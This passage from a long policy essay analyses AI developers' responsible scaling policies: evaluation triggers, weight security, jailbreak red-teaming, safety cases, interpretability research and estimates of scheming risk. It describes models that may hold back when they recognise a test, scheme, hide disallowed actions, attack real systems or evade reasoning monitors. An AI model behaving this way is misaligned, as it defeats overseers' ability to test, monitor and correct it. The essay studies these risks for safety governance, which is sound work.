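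The defenders in the forum had described this result, and Anthropic (2026) later credited the policy with pushing it to build stronger safeguards. But this was an easy test of the commitment to stop, because a company gives up much less by treating an ambiguous result as positive when its safeguards already exist. If the safeguards had been six months late, Anthropic would have had to hold back its best model over a danger it could not demonstrate.

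### Tests that underestimate a model

A trigger fails if the tests don't reveal what a model can do, because the pause then comes too late or not at all. In version 1.0 of its policy, Anthropic admitted that nobody could put a true upper limit on what a generative model can do. A model may refuse a dangerous task that it could perform, or do badly midway through training because it hasn't been through the later stages. It may also recognise a test and hold back. The new techniques that Krueger warned about may later reveal more abilities.

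Testers try to avoid refusals by using versions of the model without safety training. Even this can mislead. According to the system card, the finished models scored higher on the first of the two virology tasks than the versions Anthropic had prepared for testing. Anthropic also ran a set of laboratory-biology questions without giving the models search or bioinformatics tools, which a real attacker might have.

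The scoring method matters too. On questions about unusual biological engineering, Opus 4 averaged 0.45, but it scored 0.81 when only the best of 30 attempts at each question counted. Anthropic used the average because, it argued, an attacker could not tell which answer was right. That argument is reasonable, but it depends on a guess about the attacker, and if the guess is wrong, the higher score is more relevant.

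### Tests too easy to rule danger out

Most of Anthropic's tests in 2025 were what it called rule-out evaluations. If a model fails an easy test of a skill that an attacker would need, the developer can be fairly confident that the model is not dangerous in that way. If it passes, the developer learns little, because real attacks are much harder than the test. As models improve, they pass more of these tests, so the developer can rule out fewer dangers but still lacks proof that the models are dangerous.

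This had already happened to some of the tests by May 2025. For example, Anthropic used the experts' average score of 22.1% as its threshold on a set of difficult virology questions. Sonnet 3.7, which Anthropic had released under ASL-2, had exceeded it.

*Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025), written for the research group Epoch AI, examined eight developers' biological tests. Question-and-answer benchmarks made up about 40% of Anthropic's tests, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's, and models were quickly reaching top scores on most public ones. Low scores on these benchmarks were good evidence of low risk, but high scores were highly ambiguous. The tests hardly covered manual laboratory skill or access to equipment, which sceptics of the danger regard as the main obstacles. Ho and Berg concluded that the tests did not provide strong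 evidence that a model could enable an amateur to build a biological weapon. They still thought Anthropic was largely justified in activating ASL-3, because the tests could not rule out that possibility either.

Rule-in evaluations, which show that a model has crossed a threshold, are harder to run and usually involve uplift trials. Anthropic's trial could hardly have shown this. Ho and Berg pointed out that with the internet group at 25%, a fivefold improvement would mean a score of 125%. In a reply quoted in *Claude 4 You*, someone at Anthropic acknowledged that the measure was "a bit weird in the way it caps out" and added that the company used several others. Anthropic's alternative criterion for significant risk was a raw uplift of at least 0.8. If that means the difference between the two groups' scores, it would have required a score of 105%. Unless the grading allowed scores above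 100%, no model could have met either criterion, however dangerous it was, so the trial could only rule ASL-3 out or leave the matter open.

Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (July 2025) compared seven companies and listed a trial only for Anthropic, though Ho and Berg mentioned one that tested Meta's older Llama 3. They also warned that companies have an incentive to test too little or to report less than they find, because a positive result brings restrictions. They suggested that outside testers may deserve more trust.

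By February 2026, Anthropic's models passed most of the biological tests it could run quickly. The company wrote that it was in a "zone of ambiguity", where it could no longer make a strong argument that a given model's risk was low, but could not make a strong argument from the tests alone that it was high. It had supported an extensive trial in a real laboratory, but the results were also ambiguous, partly because more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. At the growth rate Anthropic estimated for 2018 to 2024, the newest model at the end of a six-month study would have six times the effective compute of the model studied, a gap as large as the entire original safety buffer.

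In July 2026, Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5 as having the capabilities relevant to making known chemical and biological weapons, but not those relevant to making new ones, and applied ASL-3 protections.

Anthropic has relied more openly on judgement for a separate threshold, which concerns models that could automate AI research. In 2025 the threshold was the ability to do all the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic. Opus 4 improved on some research tasks but did worse than Sonnet 3.7 on one suite of them. Anthropic also asked its own researchers, who all agreed that the model did not meet the threshold. In July 2026 it judged that Opus 5 was not close to substituting for its research scientists and engineers. Anthropic's researchers know the work better than outsiders do, but they work for a company that would face stricter requirements if they said a model met the threshold.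 Under version 2.2 of the policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of carrying it out, made the final decision on whether a model was far enough below a threshold.

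## What has to be in place before scaling resumes

Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer also decided whether the company met the resumption criterion, meaning that its safeguards were good enough to continue past a threshold. Anthropic wrote fairly detailed criteria for securing the weights and preventing misuse. For assurance that the model itself behaves safely, it had only speculative notes in 2023 and a short outline in 2025.

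### A rule with two test scores

One commenter on *RSPs are pauses done right* used two invented tests to illustrate the kind of rule a good policy would contain. If a model scores above 20 on a "Hubinger Deception Screener", its developer stops scaling until the model scores below 10 on the more conservative "Smith Deception Test". The commenter also wanted developers to name in advance the safeguards they would use once a test gave a warning, and to explain why they expected those safeguards to work.

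The example clearly answers four questions that apply to any resumption criterion: whether it is measurable, what evidence counts, who decides and who checks. The criterion is measurable because it requires a score below 10, and the evidence is the result of a test that the developer named beforehand. Nobody has to judge whether the model is safe enough, because the decision depends only on the score, and an outsider with access to the model can rerun the test. The gap between the two scores also prevents a developer from resuming after a small change that lowers the score from 21 to 19, which a single cut-off at 20 would allow.

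A developer in this position has a strong incentive to train the model until it passes the Smith test. This training might make the model honest, or it might only teach it which answers pass. The rule works only if the test still measures deception after a developer has tried hard to pass it, and nobody had such a test in 2023.

### Security of the weights

Under version 2.2 of its policy, if a model in training became at least as capable as one that needed ASL-3 security, Anthropic would pause training until it had implemented the ASL-3 Security Standard "and established it is sufficient for the model". The standard mostly concerned which thieves the company had to keep out, and Anthropic changed this requirement over time.

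In version 1.0, Anthropic promised that non-state attackers would be unlikely to steal the weights of an ASL-3 model, and that states could not steal them without significant expense. The promise excluded about ten non-state groups with the resources or backing of a state, which Anthropic planned to consider at higher levels. An appendix said Anthropic would store the weights centrally and allow access only through managed interfaces, never by direct download. It would also require more than one person for sensitive actions, set traps for intruders, search its premises for signs of intrusion and maintain a team that attacked its own systems. An auditor allowed inside the company could have checked most of these measures.

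Anthropic replaced the list in October 2024 with a description of the result it wanted, so that it could change its methods as it learned more. Version 2.2 required the weights to be "highly protected" against most attackers, including activist and criminal hackers, terrorist organisations, corporate spies, state programmes that attack many targets with generic methods, and employees without access to the systems that process the weights. The company no longer had to protect the weights against states that targeted it specifically, for instance with newly devised attacks or by recruiting an insider. It reasoned that further testing should confirm that an ASL-3 model would not add much to what such states could already do.

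Version 2.2 took effect on 14 May 2025, the month Anthropic first applied its ASL-3 safeguards, and narrowed the standard further. Until then, the only insiders Anthropic had explicitly excluded were highly sophisticated ones working for a state. Version 2.2 excluded every employee who had, or could request, access to the systems that process the weights. Anthropic explained that the danger from biological weapons at this level came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that they were more likely to get one through a universal jailbreak, a technique that defeats a model's safeguards on almost any request, than through theft. Few employees could steal the weights, so employees added little to the overall risk.

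That argument is reasonable if the thief keeps the weights, but less so if the thief publishes them, since a single theft would then give many people access to the model. The timing also left outsiders unable to tell whether Anthropic relaxed the standard because the risk was small or because it could not have met the earlier version in time.

A company can't directly measure whether it is "highly protected". The absence of known thefts proves little, because a competent thief may go unnoticed. Anthropic instead listed kinds of evidence: an analysis of likely attacks based on a public catalogue of hackers' techniques, agreement with industry security standards, and plans for audits. It expected the audits to include an independent check of its risk assessment, checks on a sample of its controls, and regular attacks by recognised outside experts. The only number in the standard was an expectation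 that security would occupy roughly 5–10% of employees, which can indicate a company's effort but not whether the weights are safe.

### Prevention of misuse

The capability tests that trigger ASL-3 use a model without its safeguards. To decide whether the company may deploy the model, testers attack it while its refusals, filters and monitoring are active, an exercise called red-teaming.

In version 1.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic committed not to deploy an ASL-3 model until world-class experts, working with skilled prompt writers, had tried and failed to get information from it that would significantly enable a catastrophe. It expected this testing to take at least many dozens of hours for each subject, such as biological weapons or cyberattacks. It also considered controlled experiments in which people with the skills of real attackers would work with or without the model.

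The red-teamers had to test the model in every form the company offered, with fine-tuning access if customers had it. Anthropic acknowledged that a model might never pass if the company published its weights or allowed unmoderated fine-tuning, since users could then remove the safeguards. The criterion therefore came close to banning the open release of ASL-3 models.

Anthropic also promised to respond quickly when somebody found a way around the safeguards. It suggested, for example, fixing a weakness within half the time an attacker would realistically need to cause a catastrophe with it, or five days if the attack would take ten. It would keep users' prompts and the model's answers for at least 30 days, and apply the same monitoring to its own staff.

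By 2025 the criterion was more loosely worded but covered more safeguards. Version 2.2 required Anthropic to show that realistic attackers were "highly unlikely to be able to consistently elicit" information that would greatly increase their ability to cause catastrophic harm, so an occasional success by the red team no longer meant failure. Red-teaming was now one of seven requirements, alongside layered defences, rapid repair, monitoring and controls on users who receive a less restricted version of the model.

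Anthropic removed the minimum hours and did not set a pass mark, explaining in a footnote that a principled one would depend on things like how well the company monitored use and how fast it could respond to jailbreaks. For example, if attackers break a filter every week but staff repair it within an hour, the filter is open for about 52 hours a year. If they break another filter only once a year but nobody repairs it for three months, it is open for about 2,200 hours. A red team that recorded only how often it got through would rate the second filter as better.

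Anthropic could have addressed this by limiting the total exposure. Version 2.2 moved towards such a limit by requiring the company to specify in advance what evidence would show that the deployed system was within the "accepted risk range". But Anthropic chose both the range and the evidence, and the policy stated neither.

Zach Stein-Perlman, who has criticised scaling policies as mostly toothless, described adequate evidence more simply. He thought a capable red team should try to break the safeguards and use the model for harm, and should either fail or find the work so costly that the model does not make harm cheaper. He did not think it was enough to show that a model almost always refuses the questions in a benchmark. The cost condition comes closer to a measurable criterion than "highly unlikely", because testers can compare the cost of getting help from the model with the cost of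 getting it elsewhere.

### Assurance about the model's own behaviour

Version 1.0 had no separate criterion of this kind for ASL-3 models because Anthropic thought such a model probably couldn't survive on its own in the real world or overcome even simple measures to stop it from stealing its own weights. The risk became serious only at ASL-4, which the company guessed might include models that could keep copying themselves, gathering resources and avoiding shutdown indefinitely unless people made a focused effort to stop them.

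For those models, Anthropic thought it would need an "affirmative case" that they would not try on their own initiative to undermine its safety measures or cause a large-scale catastrophe. This is a form of safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The developer has to give positive reasons to believe the model is safe, not just report that it found no danger. Anthropic wrote that such evidence was generally impossible to produce in 2023. Producing it would require progress in interpretability, training methods and evaluation, including ways to tell whether a model was undermining the evaluation itself.

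Anthropic also suggested that ASL-4 would require making it prohibitively costly to steal the model, even for a state with help from many employees and the model itself. Automated monitors would watch all use of the model and raise alarms that led to a shutdown. Red-teamers would confirm that the model could not do harm faster than the monitors could react, and outside auditors would verify the measures. Anthropic stressed that these ideas were guesses, but it promised to define ASL-4 before training any ASL-3 model.

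In October 2024, Anthropic tied the affirmative case to a new threshold for models that could either do all the work of an entry-level AI researcher or dramatically speed up AI development. For models that reached it, Anthropic expected to require a "strong" case addressing the risk that they would pursue misaligned goals. It would specify the requirements once models could do a wide range of software tasks that took an expert two to eight hours.

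The company dropped its promise to define the next level in advance with version 2.1, in March 2025. It explained that dangerous capabilities do not come grouped in neat levels, and that it made more sense to reconsider the whole list of thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. The same version split the AI research threshold in two and added a threshold for models that could substantially help a moderately resourced state develop weapons. These were the requirements two months later, in version 2.2:

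- A model that could substantially help a state's weapons programme would probably need ASL-4 safeguards against theft and misuse. Anthropic planned to describe these in a future update.
- A model that could replace an entry-level researcher would need ASL-3 security and an affirmative case. The case had to identify the most immediate risks from misaligned goals and explain how the company had reduced them to acceptable levels.
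- A model that could dramatically accelerate AI development would need at least ASL-4 security, and Anthropic expected to require an affirmative case as well.

Hubinger later said that the ASL-4 thresholds were clearly specified, and noted that Anthropic had tested Claude Opus 4 against the state-weapons and entry-level-researcher thresholds before releasing it. He was right about the thresholds, but they determine when a developer needs stronger safeguards. The policy still did not specify what the ASL-4 safeguards were.

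Anthropic had committed to describe the safeguards for each threshold before training or deploying a model that reached it, so formally it could not continue until it had written the missing standard. But Anthropic would write that standard itself. Without the earlier deadline, it might do so after a model was partly or fully trained, when it would have the most reason to choose a standard it could already meet.

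Anthropic's outline of an affirmative case differed from the test Hubinger imagined in 2023. His plan required a developer to understand a model well enough to rule out hidden dangers. Anthropic's case could also rely on the model's limited capabilities and on monitoring. The company might therefore pass without showing that the model's aims were good, if it could show that the model could not do much harm even if its aims were bad.

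In a comment on *RSPs are pauses done right*, a researcher at Redwood Research argued that strong evidence that a model cannot cause a catastrophe, or that it would never try, is sufficient. Moderately strong evidence for both could also suffice if the two bodies of evidence were independent enough. The researcher thought that restrictions and monitoring might soon support a barely acceptable case for AI systems of around human ability, with a 1–5% risk of doom per year, but were unlikely to work for systems far beyond human ability. A policy that requires only "acceptable levels" of risk doesn't settle whether 1% a year would be acceptable.

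### Who decides and who checks

The answers under version 2.2 differ most from the invented two-score rule on who decides:

| | Security of the weights | Prevention of misuse | The model's own behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it measurable? | Partly; no test for "highly protected" | Partly; red-teaming gives results but has no pass mark | No agreed measure |
| What evidence counts? | Attack analysis, industry standards, audits | Red-teaming, speed of repair, monitoring of use | A written argument about capabilities, alignment and controls |
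| Who decides? | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | No separate procedure |
| Who checks? | Auditors and outside testers, who report to management | Internal reviewers, and outside experts in some cases | Not specified |

The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer based their decision on a Safeguards Report, in which Anthropic documented its measures and argued that they met the standard. Before moving forward, they had to share their decision to proceed with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that the company consults on changes to the policy, but the policy did not give either body a vote. Comments from other staff and outside experts were mainly meant to improve later assessments, though in high-stakes cases the two officers would "likely" ask for comments before deciding.

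Anthropic also promised to commission an outside review about once a year. The reviewers would check whether the company had followed its procedures, not whether the safeguards were adequate. The company could pass the review even if the two officers had approved a poor safeguard, as long as they had written the required reports and notified the required people.

Among the other developers' policies, OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, came closest to the two-score rule. OpenAI rated a model's risk as low, medium, high or critical, both before and after it applied safeguards. It could develop the model further only if the rating after safeguards was high or lower, and deploy it only if that rating was medium or lower. Paused work could therefore resume once safeguards had lowered the rating enough, but OpenAI's own leadership decided whether they had.

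In April 2025, OpenAI replaced the four ratings with two capability thresholds. A model that reached the High threshold needed safeguards that sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm before OpenAI could deploy it. A model that reached the Critical threshold also needed such safeguards during development. An internal group reviewed the evidence and made recommendations to the leadership. OpenAI had not yet specified the safeguards for Critical models, and committed to halt further development of any such model until it had specified them.

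Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, as revised in 2025, matched dangerous capabilities to recommended levels of security and required a safety case before general deployment. One of the company's governance bodies judged whether the case was adequate. If no adequate safeguards were available, the company might pause deployment or further development until they were. The framework proposed automated monitoring of the written reasoning of models that might deceive their developers. It left safeguards for models that could evade this monitoring to future research.

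All three companies were therefore most specific about outsiders stealing or misusing a model, and least specific about a model acting against its developer. They also kept the decision to resume scaling for themselves. A critic who compared their early policies found that each company assumed its executives would decide when the safeguards were sufficient, without committing to explain their reasoning.

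### The criticism of vagueness

The commenter who invented the two scores found little resembling them in the first policies. The commenter picked out three commitments from the 22 pages Anthropic published in 2023: to test models at every fourfold increase in effective compute, to have good security before building models that could help make biological weapons, and to define ASL-4 once such models existed. The commenter thought that, for models capable of takeover, Anthropic was in effect asking the public to trust it to work something out while it kept scaling.

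The commenter worried mainly about what policymakers would conclude. The debate seemed to involve a motte-and-bailey, in which people promote an ambitious claim but retreat to a modest one when challenged. Advocates of scaling policies could describe them to governments as a way to scale safely, and tell critics that they were only a first step. The commenter would have preferred the companies to say plainly that the commitments were woefully insufficient and that the world might need to pause for decades.

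Joe Collman agreed with almost all of this, but thought that even a policy full of precise tests would be inadequate, because tests cover only the dangers that somebody has thought of. He wanted strong evidence that no unforeseen problem would cause a catastrophe, and if nobody could estimate that risk, he thought developers should pause until they could. He expected companies to omit this condition because they did not know how to test for it.

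Collman also objected to defining each safety level only when models approached it. This gave the impression that a company would choose the strongest safeguards it could achieve in time to keep scaling, rather than safeguards that were clearly sufficient. He suggested setting very conservative limits and relaxing them only after outsiders had reviewed a compelling argument for the change. He also wanted companies to admit explicitly that a pause might last for years. His objection to defining levels late became stronger in March 2025, when Anthropic removed its deadline for defining the next level.

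Simeon Campos, writing as simeon_c (2023), argued in *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong* that scaling policies lacked basic components of risk management and presented a misleadingly rosy picture. He included a table comparing the policies with ISO 31000, a general standard for managing risk. In a comment on Karnofsky's post about pausing, Campos wrote that several experts he had spoken to put the catastrophic risk from ASL-3 systems at 1%. He thought "catastrophic scaling" would be a more accurate name if they were right. He proposed calling the documents voluntary safety commitments.

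This criticism applies to the wording of Anthropic's criteria as late as 2025. In version 2.2, Anthropic wrote that its safeguards were meant to reduce risks to "acceptable levels", but it did not say what probability of catastrophe it would accept. Two people could agree on all the evidence about a model and still disagree about whether the company met its own criterion, because one would accept a 1% risk and the other would not. Stating a number would let outsiders object to the level the company had chosen, although the risk would still be hard to estimate.

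Campos asked for an example of any field in which voluntary commitments had become more ambitious within five years. He could think of fields such as aviation where it had happened, but over decades and after many crashes. Karnofsky answered that the scaling policies were first versions, and that companies often revise their own policies faster than a whole industry revises its standards. Anthropic did revise its policy quickly, with three new versions in 20 months. Those versions added thresholds, internal reports and an outside review of procedure, but also shortened the list of attackers the company had to keep out and removed the deadline for defining the next level.

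### Whether early precision would help

In a comment on *RSPs are pauses done right*, aysja agreed that concrete criteria for ending a pause would be good to have, but thought it dangerous to expect them before anyone could supply them. Aysja feared that researchers under pressure to produce something measurable would use the measures they already had, even if these had little to do with whether a system was safe.

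The comment illustrated this with neuroscience. Researchers who study attention can easily measure reaction times and electrical activity in the brain, so they run many experiments that record these measures while changing the number of green blocks on a screen. The experiments lead to papers, conferences and grants, but the same researchers often admit privately that they have no idea what attention is. Aysja expected safety tests to create a similar illusion of understanding. Each demand for a concrete proposal would push researchers to appear to understand more than they did, which would encourage further demands.

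If aysja is right, the two-score rule is a useful example but also shows a risk. A company that adopted it in 2023 would have had to build a deception test from whatever measurements were available. The criterion would have been measurable and open to outside checking, but a passing score might have been no evidence against deception.

Hubinger agreed with most of this and replied that he was asking for concrete tests only of capabilities. He thought it unfair to criticise his plan for assuming that somebody would eventually find good safety tests, since every account of how AI could go well had to assume a solution to something. Another commenter answered that criticising an assumption is still useful, particularly if it is hidden in a proposal's framing, and that critics should not need an alternative plan to do so.

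Hubinger also thought companies should wait to define the higher levels until researchers knew what to measure, despite demands to define them immediately. In the meantime, companies should state openly that the criterion was missing. He thought any test of understanding written in 2023 would probably evaluate the wrong thing and be easy to game. A company might pass it, and regulators might copy it into law.

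Another defender told the critic who invented the two scores that Anthropic and ARC Evals had not been reckless. The defender would have welcomed specific tests and proven safeguards, but said that writing a policy that contained them was an unsolved problem, and doubted that anyone in the discussion could write much better commitments. The critic answered that if nobody could write an adequate policy, companies and their advisers should tell governments so instead of promoting the inadequate ones. The critic also guessed that one or two weeks of work with a few advisers would produce better commitments, though these would probably be more burdensome for Anthropic.

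Another reader took a middle position, accepting the policy as an outline and a promise to finish the important parts later. But in this reader's view, Anthropic could have included its best current safety argument for an ASL-4 model, using only existing science, and explained why that argument was not good enough. This would have avoided the false standard that Hubinger feared. It would also have let outsiders compare the argument with the eventual requirement and notice if the company had adopted a criterion much like one it had once called inadequate.

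A commenter made the most direct challenge to Hubinger's defence of leaving the test of understanding unspecified. The commenter argued that a company that could not yet write the test could still state what it must achieve and who must approve it. For example, a proposed test might count only if at least two of three named researchers, David Krueger, Wei Dai and Abram Demski, agreed that it was good enough. All three are known for taking the dangers seriously. Without such a condition, the commenter wanted every page to carry a warning in huge red letters that the policy was inadequate to ensure safety.

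This proposal specifies who decides and who checks, even though nobody can yet say what to measure. Its obvious drawbacks are that a company would give outsiders a veto over its most valuable product, and that the judges could be wrong, disagree or lack the access they needed. But it would meet part of Aguirre's objection that a pause should not end merely because a company believes it has the right safeguards. A later commenter who defended scaling policies suggested a milder procedure, in which the developer would stop at the last point where it knew how to manage the risk, publish its new requirements and give the public a chance to scrutinise them before going further.

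Anthropic adopted neither arrangement in version 2.2. It promised to publish changes to the policy before they took effect, but it did not set a minimum period for outsiders to respond, and two of its own officers still judged its safeguards. One critic had suggested asking companies which criteria they would accept without already being confident of meeting them. The critic wrote that it would be useful to know if no company would accept any, because that would mean scaling policies were a way to avoid pausing.

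## Whether safety research is the way out of the pause

A paused developer can use known methods to build some of the safeguards it needs to resume, but others depend on discoveries that nobody can schedule. In version 1.0 of its policy, Anthropic warned that its higher safety levels "may sometimes require research or technical breakthroughs". It expected to need breakthroughs in particular for positive evidence that a model is safe, while its requirements for preventing theft and misuse were more familiar.

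### Engineering and research in each safeguard

Improving security is mostly a matter of engineering and spending, so more money and staff can speed it up. In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals with target dates, Anthropic explains that security is only as strong as its weakest link, so the company has to get "a large number of small things right". It aims to finish a strong majority of its planned improvements by July 2027.

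Some security work is experimental. Anthropic, for example, wanted to know what its main work would look like under extreme precautions, such as networks with no outside connection. In May 2026 it doubted that such networks were feasible within one to two years, and it postponed the project by four and a half months to concentrate on ordinary improvements. By October it had built prototypes to measure how much isolation would reduce productivity, which was the main open question, and it planned to run some models in isolated environments soon.

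That burden may become prohibitive for the most powerful models. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who reviewed Hubinger's post, thought a company would very likely need security that withstands the highest-priority operations of the most capable states to make a convincing safety case for AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually all intellectual work. He did not expect any company to achieve that level of security within four years, particularly without crippling its own productivity.

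Preventing misuse takes both engineering and research. Engineers know how to build filters and monitor users, but Amodei pointed out that a huge number of jailbreaks are possible and that developers can discover one only by trying it. He hoped interpretability would let developers look inside a model and block all jailbreaks systematically, which would be a research breakthrough.

Anthropic has meanwhile solved a narrower problem. In February 2026 it set out to find jailbreaks at least as well as the hundreds of outsiders in its bug bounty programme, which pays people to report them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* described this as "a research problem" on which progress might be hard to predict. The company finished in October, almost three months early. It tested its automated system on eight questions against each of three generations of its biological-weapons filters. The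 system beat the best human submission in 23 of the 24 combinations and matched it in the other. It took one or two days, compared with weeks or months for the bounties.

This improves the test more than the safeguard, because engineers still have to repair the weaknesses the system finds. But a developer that can repeat a strong attack in two days can quickly learn whether a repair worked, which it needs to know before it can meet any criterion for misuse.

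Research on the models' own behaviour has been harder to plan. The roadmap used to include a goal called "Upholding Claude's Constitution", after the document that describes how Anthropic wants its models to behave. Anthropic retired the goal in October 2026 to consider which goals are most effective for alignment. By then it had made interpretability an important part of its assessments and had tested its own alignment arguments, though less extensively than it had intended. It had also checked samples of its training data but found nothing that existing reviews had missed. The October roadmap still had dated targets for security and misuse, but for alignment it had only a promise to keep the published Constitution up to date.

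### Hubinger's incentive argument

Hubinger's plan was meant to make companies put resources into the missing research. A developer that could not pass the final evaluation he proposed, the understanding-based one, would have to make progress in mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out what the parts of a network compute and how they produce its behaviour. In *RSPs are pauses done right*, Hubinger expected this to force "a reroute of resources from scaling to interpretability".

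A company normally earns more by spending its next dollar on capability than on safety research, because customers pay for a better model and not for an explanation of how it works. During a pause, the company may not build a more capable model, and it can regain permission only by explaining the one it has. The commercial pressure that usually drives scaling would then lead the company to fund safety research.

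Three things must be true for this to work:

- The gate binds, so the company cannot continue scaling without passing.
- Research can produce a pass in a time the company can survive.
- A pass shows that the model is safe. Otherwise the company has an incentive to find the cheapest way of passing.

Nobody has yet tested the first condition, because none of the three leading companies' 2025 policies included such a condition, and Anthropic had not written its ASL-4 standard. Greenblatt's doubts about voluntary pauses also apply here, because the pause might have to last many years, and the company would lose its place at the frontier.

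A company that pauses can also assign staff to work other than safety research. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, supported a pause in which a company moves people to both alignment and product work, and resumes training if its pause does not lead others to stop. Product work would make the pause easier to afford, but it would also weaken the incentive Hubinger describes, because the company could increase its income without understanding its models better. Companies also sometimes move staff to safety work without a conditional pause, as Anthropic did in 2026.

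### Whether research can produce a pass

Anthropic's interpretability team used to concentrate on the kind of understanding that Hubinger's gate requires, trying to break networks into interpretable components and describe how they interact. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Lindsey explained that a complete account of a model's mechanisms had proved difficult, and that over the past year the team had shifted towards work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

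The team also had more urgent problems. Claude and other systems had attacked real people's computer systems and tried to hide actions they were not allowed to take, and investigators wanted to know what had led to this. Models were also solving more problems without writing out their reasoning, which made what they did write less useful to read. Lindsey reported that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better at this than earlier Claude models. OpenAI had found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

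Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier. Nanda, Smith and six colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that they had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering of networks to solving practical problems directly.

These changes count against Hubinger's success story, which depends on the evaluations being ready in time. They bear less on his incentive argument, because both teams chose their projects while their companies kept releasing new models, and so had good reason to prefer results they could use immediately. A company that had stopped scaling might put far more people and chips into fully understanding its model, and its researchers would be studying a model that didn't change. Even so, Greenblatt thought it very unlikely, though not impossible, that anyone would fully reverse-engineer a model within four years.

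There is also some evidence that interpreting neural networks is easier than researchers had thought. Many of them believed that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons and have to be untangled before anyone can study them. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that this was mostly a misreading of early examples. In 2023, a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI found about 1.7% of a language model's neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Using better tools on a newer model, Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that around 90% of neurons have one main job, 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained.

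Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis, and the estimates come from preliminary audits that depend on what counts as one job. If the estimates are right, researchers can understand far more of a network than the two teams' changes suggest. But knowing what most neurons respond to is only the first part of what Hubinger wanted. A hidden aim might depend on the way many ordinary neurons work together, or on the few percent that nobody understands.

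### Whether a pass would show that a model is safe

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people and asked it to judge their emotions. Parts of its brain seemed to respond, because the standard analysis tested many small regions without correcting for chance matches. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) argues that the study of neural networks has the same problem. Several widely used methods can produce plausible explanations of networks that have random weights and have learned nothing.

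An explanation that convinces experts is therefore weak evidence on its own. Méloux and colleagues want researchers to test each explanation against specific alternatives and to state how uncertain it is. An understanding-based evaluation would need similar controls. Before trusting a method to clear a model, evaluators should check that it does not give an equally convincing explanation of a random network, and that it flags a model deliberately trained to have bad aims.

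Some newer methods have passed a test of the latter kind. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni, Hubinger and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for translating a model's internal activity into ordinary sentences. One copy of the model learns to turn a list of numbers from inside the model into a description, and a second copy learns to recover the numbers from the description alone. If the recovered numbers are close to the originals, the description must have carried much of the information.

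Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, the method revealed cases where the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues confirmed these findings with other methods. In a separate benchmark, automated investigators with the new tool did better at examining a deliberately misaligned model than those without it.

The training rewards accurate recovery of the numbers but does not directly reward true descriptions, so the two copies could in principle settle on descriptions that work as a code and mislead a human reader. According to Lindsey, Anthropic already runs monitors based on tools of this kind, but they are not reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

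These methods are better at showing that a model is unsafe than at showing that it is safe. If a tool uncovers a hidden aim and other methods confirm it, the developer knows that something is wrong. But if the tool finds nothing, the model may be safe or the tool may have missed the problem. Hubinger's gate requires a method that rules dangers out, but most of the recent progress has been in detecting them.

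### Greenblatt's arithmetic

In early 2025, Greenblatt gave companies less than a 20% chance of making a high-assurance safety case if they built AI that beats human experts within four years. He defined such a case as a thorough argument that a company's AI is very unlikely to cause an existential catastrophe, and suggested limiting that risk to 0.25% over the company's lifetime.

His main worry, besides security, was scheming, in which a model hides its real aims and cooperates until it can act on them. He did not expect tests to rule this out. If research on model design, experiments with deliberately bad models and observations of behaviour all turned out well, he could imagine lowering his estimate of the probability of scheming to about 3%. He thought there was roughly a 15% chance that the evidence would be that good.

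Going from 3% to 0.25% takes further evidence. The strength of evidence is its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence would be if the model were safe than if it were not. Multiplying the odds of safety by this ratio gives the new odds:

- At a 3% risk, the odds of safety are 97 to 3, or about 32 to 1.
- At a 0.25% risk, they are 99.75 to 0.25, or 399 to 1.
- The further evidence needs a likelihood ratio of 399 ÷ 32.3, or a little over 12.

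Greenblatt put the figure at 13 to 1. The developer might get it from better evidence about the model's aims, or from control, meaning restrictions and monitoring that would prevent a catastrophe even if the model were scheming. Greenblatt guessed a 40% chance that control could not provide even a tenfold improvement without making the company uncompetitive. If the two guesses are independent, the chance of getting both the favourable evidence and the tenfold improvement is 0.15 × 0.6, or 9%. With both, the remaining risk would be about 0.31%, still slightly over the limit.

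The numbers are one researcher's guesses, and the conclusion depends heavily on the risk limit. If a developer had to show only that the risk was below 5%, the favourable evidence would be enough to meet that limit for scheming, even without control measures. Greenblatt agreed that a case for 5% was more feasible, though he thought it would still need very strong security. He was also sympathetic to a limit of 1%. A policy that doesn't define "acceptable" risk therefore doesn't establish how much research would be needed to end the pause.

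AI could do some of this research itself. Greenblatt considered an optimistic schedule in which AI triples the pace of research for one year and multiplies it by ten for another. After losing half the benefit to delays and other difficulties, the developer would gain about six extra years of work. But five would come from the more powerful AI, and the developer would first need good evidence that this AI was not sabotaging the research.

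Developers have since published arguments that resemble safety cases. Anthropic now issues Risk Reports, in which it considers whether its models might carry out high-stakes sabotage. In February 2026 it believed its alignment assessments and monitoring were enough to make the case that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was "very low (though not negligible)". This is an advance on 2023, when the company had no such argument. But the argument covers weaker models than the ones Greenblatt had in mind, and "very low" could mean below 0.25%, 1% or 5%. Anthropic may not have long to prepare the harder case for stronger models, because it thinks its systems could plausibly automate the work of large, top-tier research teams as soon as early 2027.

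### Telling whether the research has succeeded

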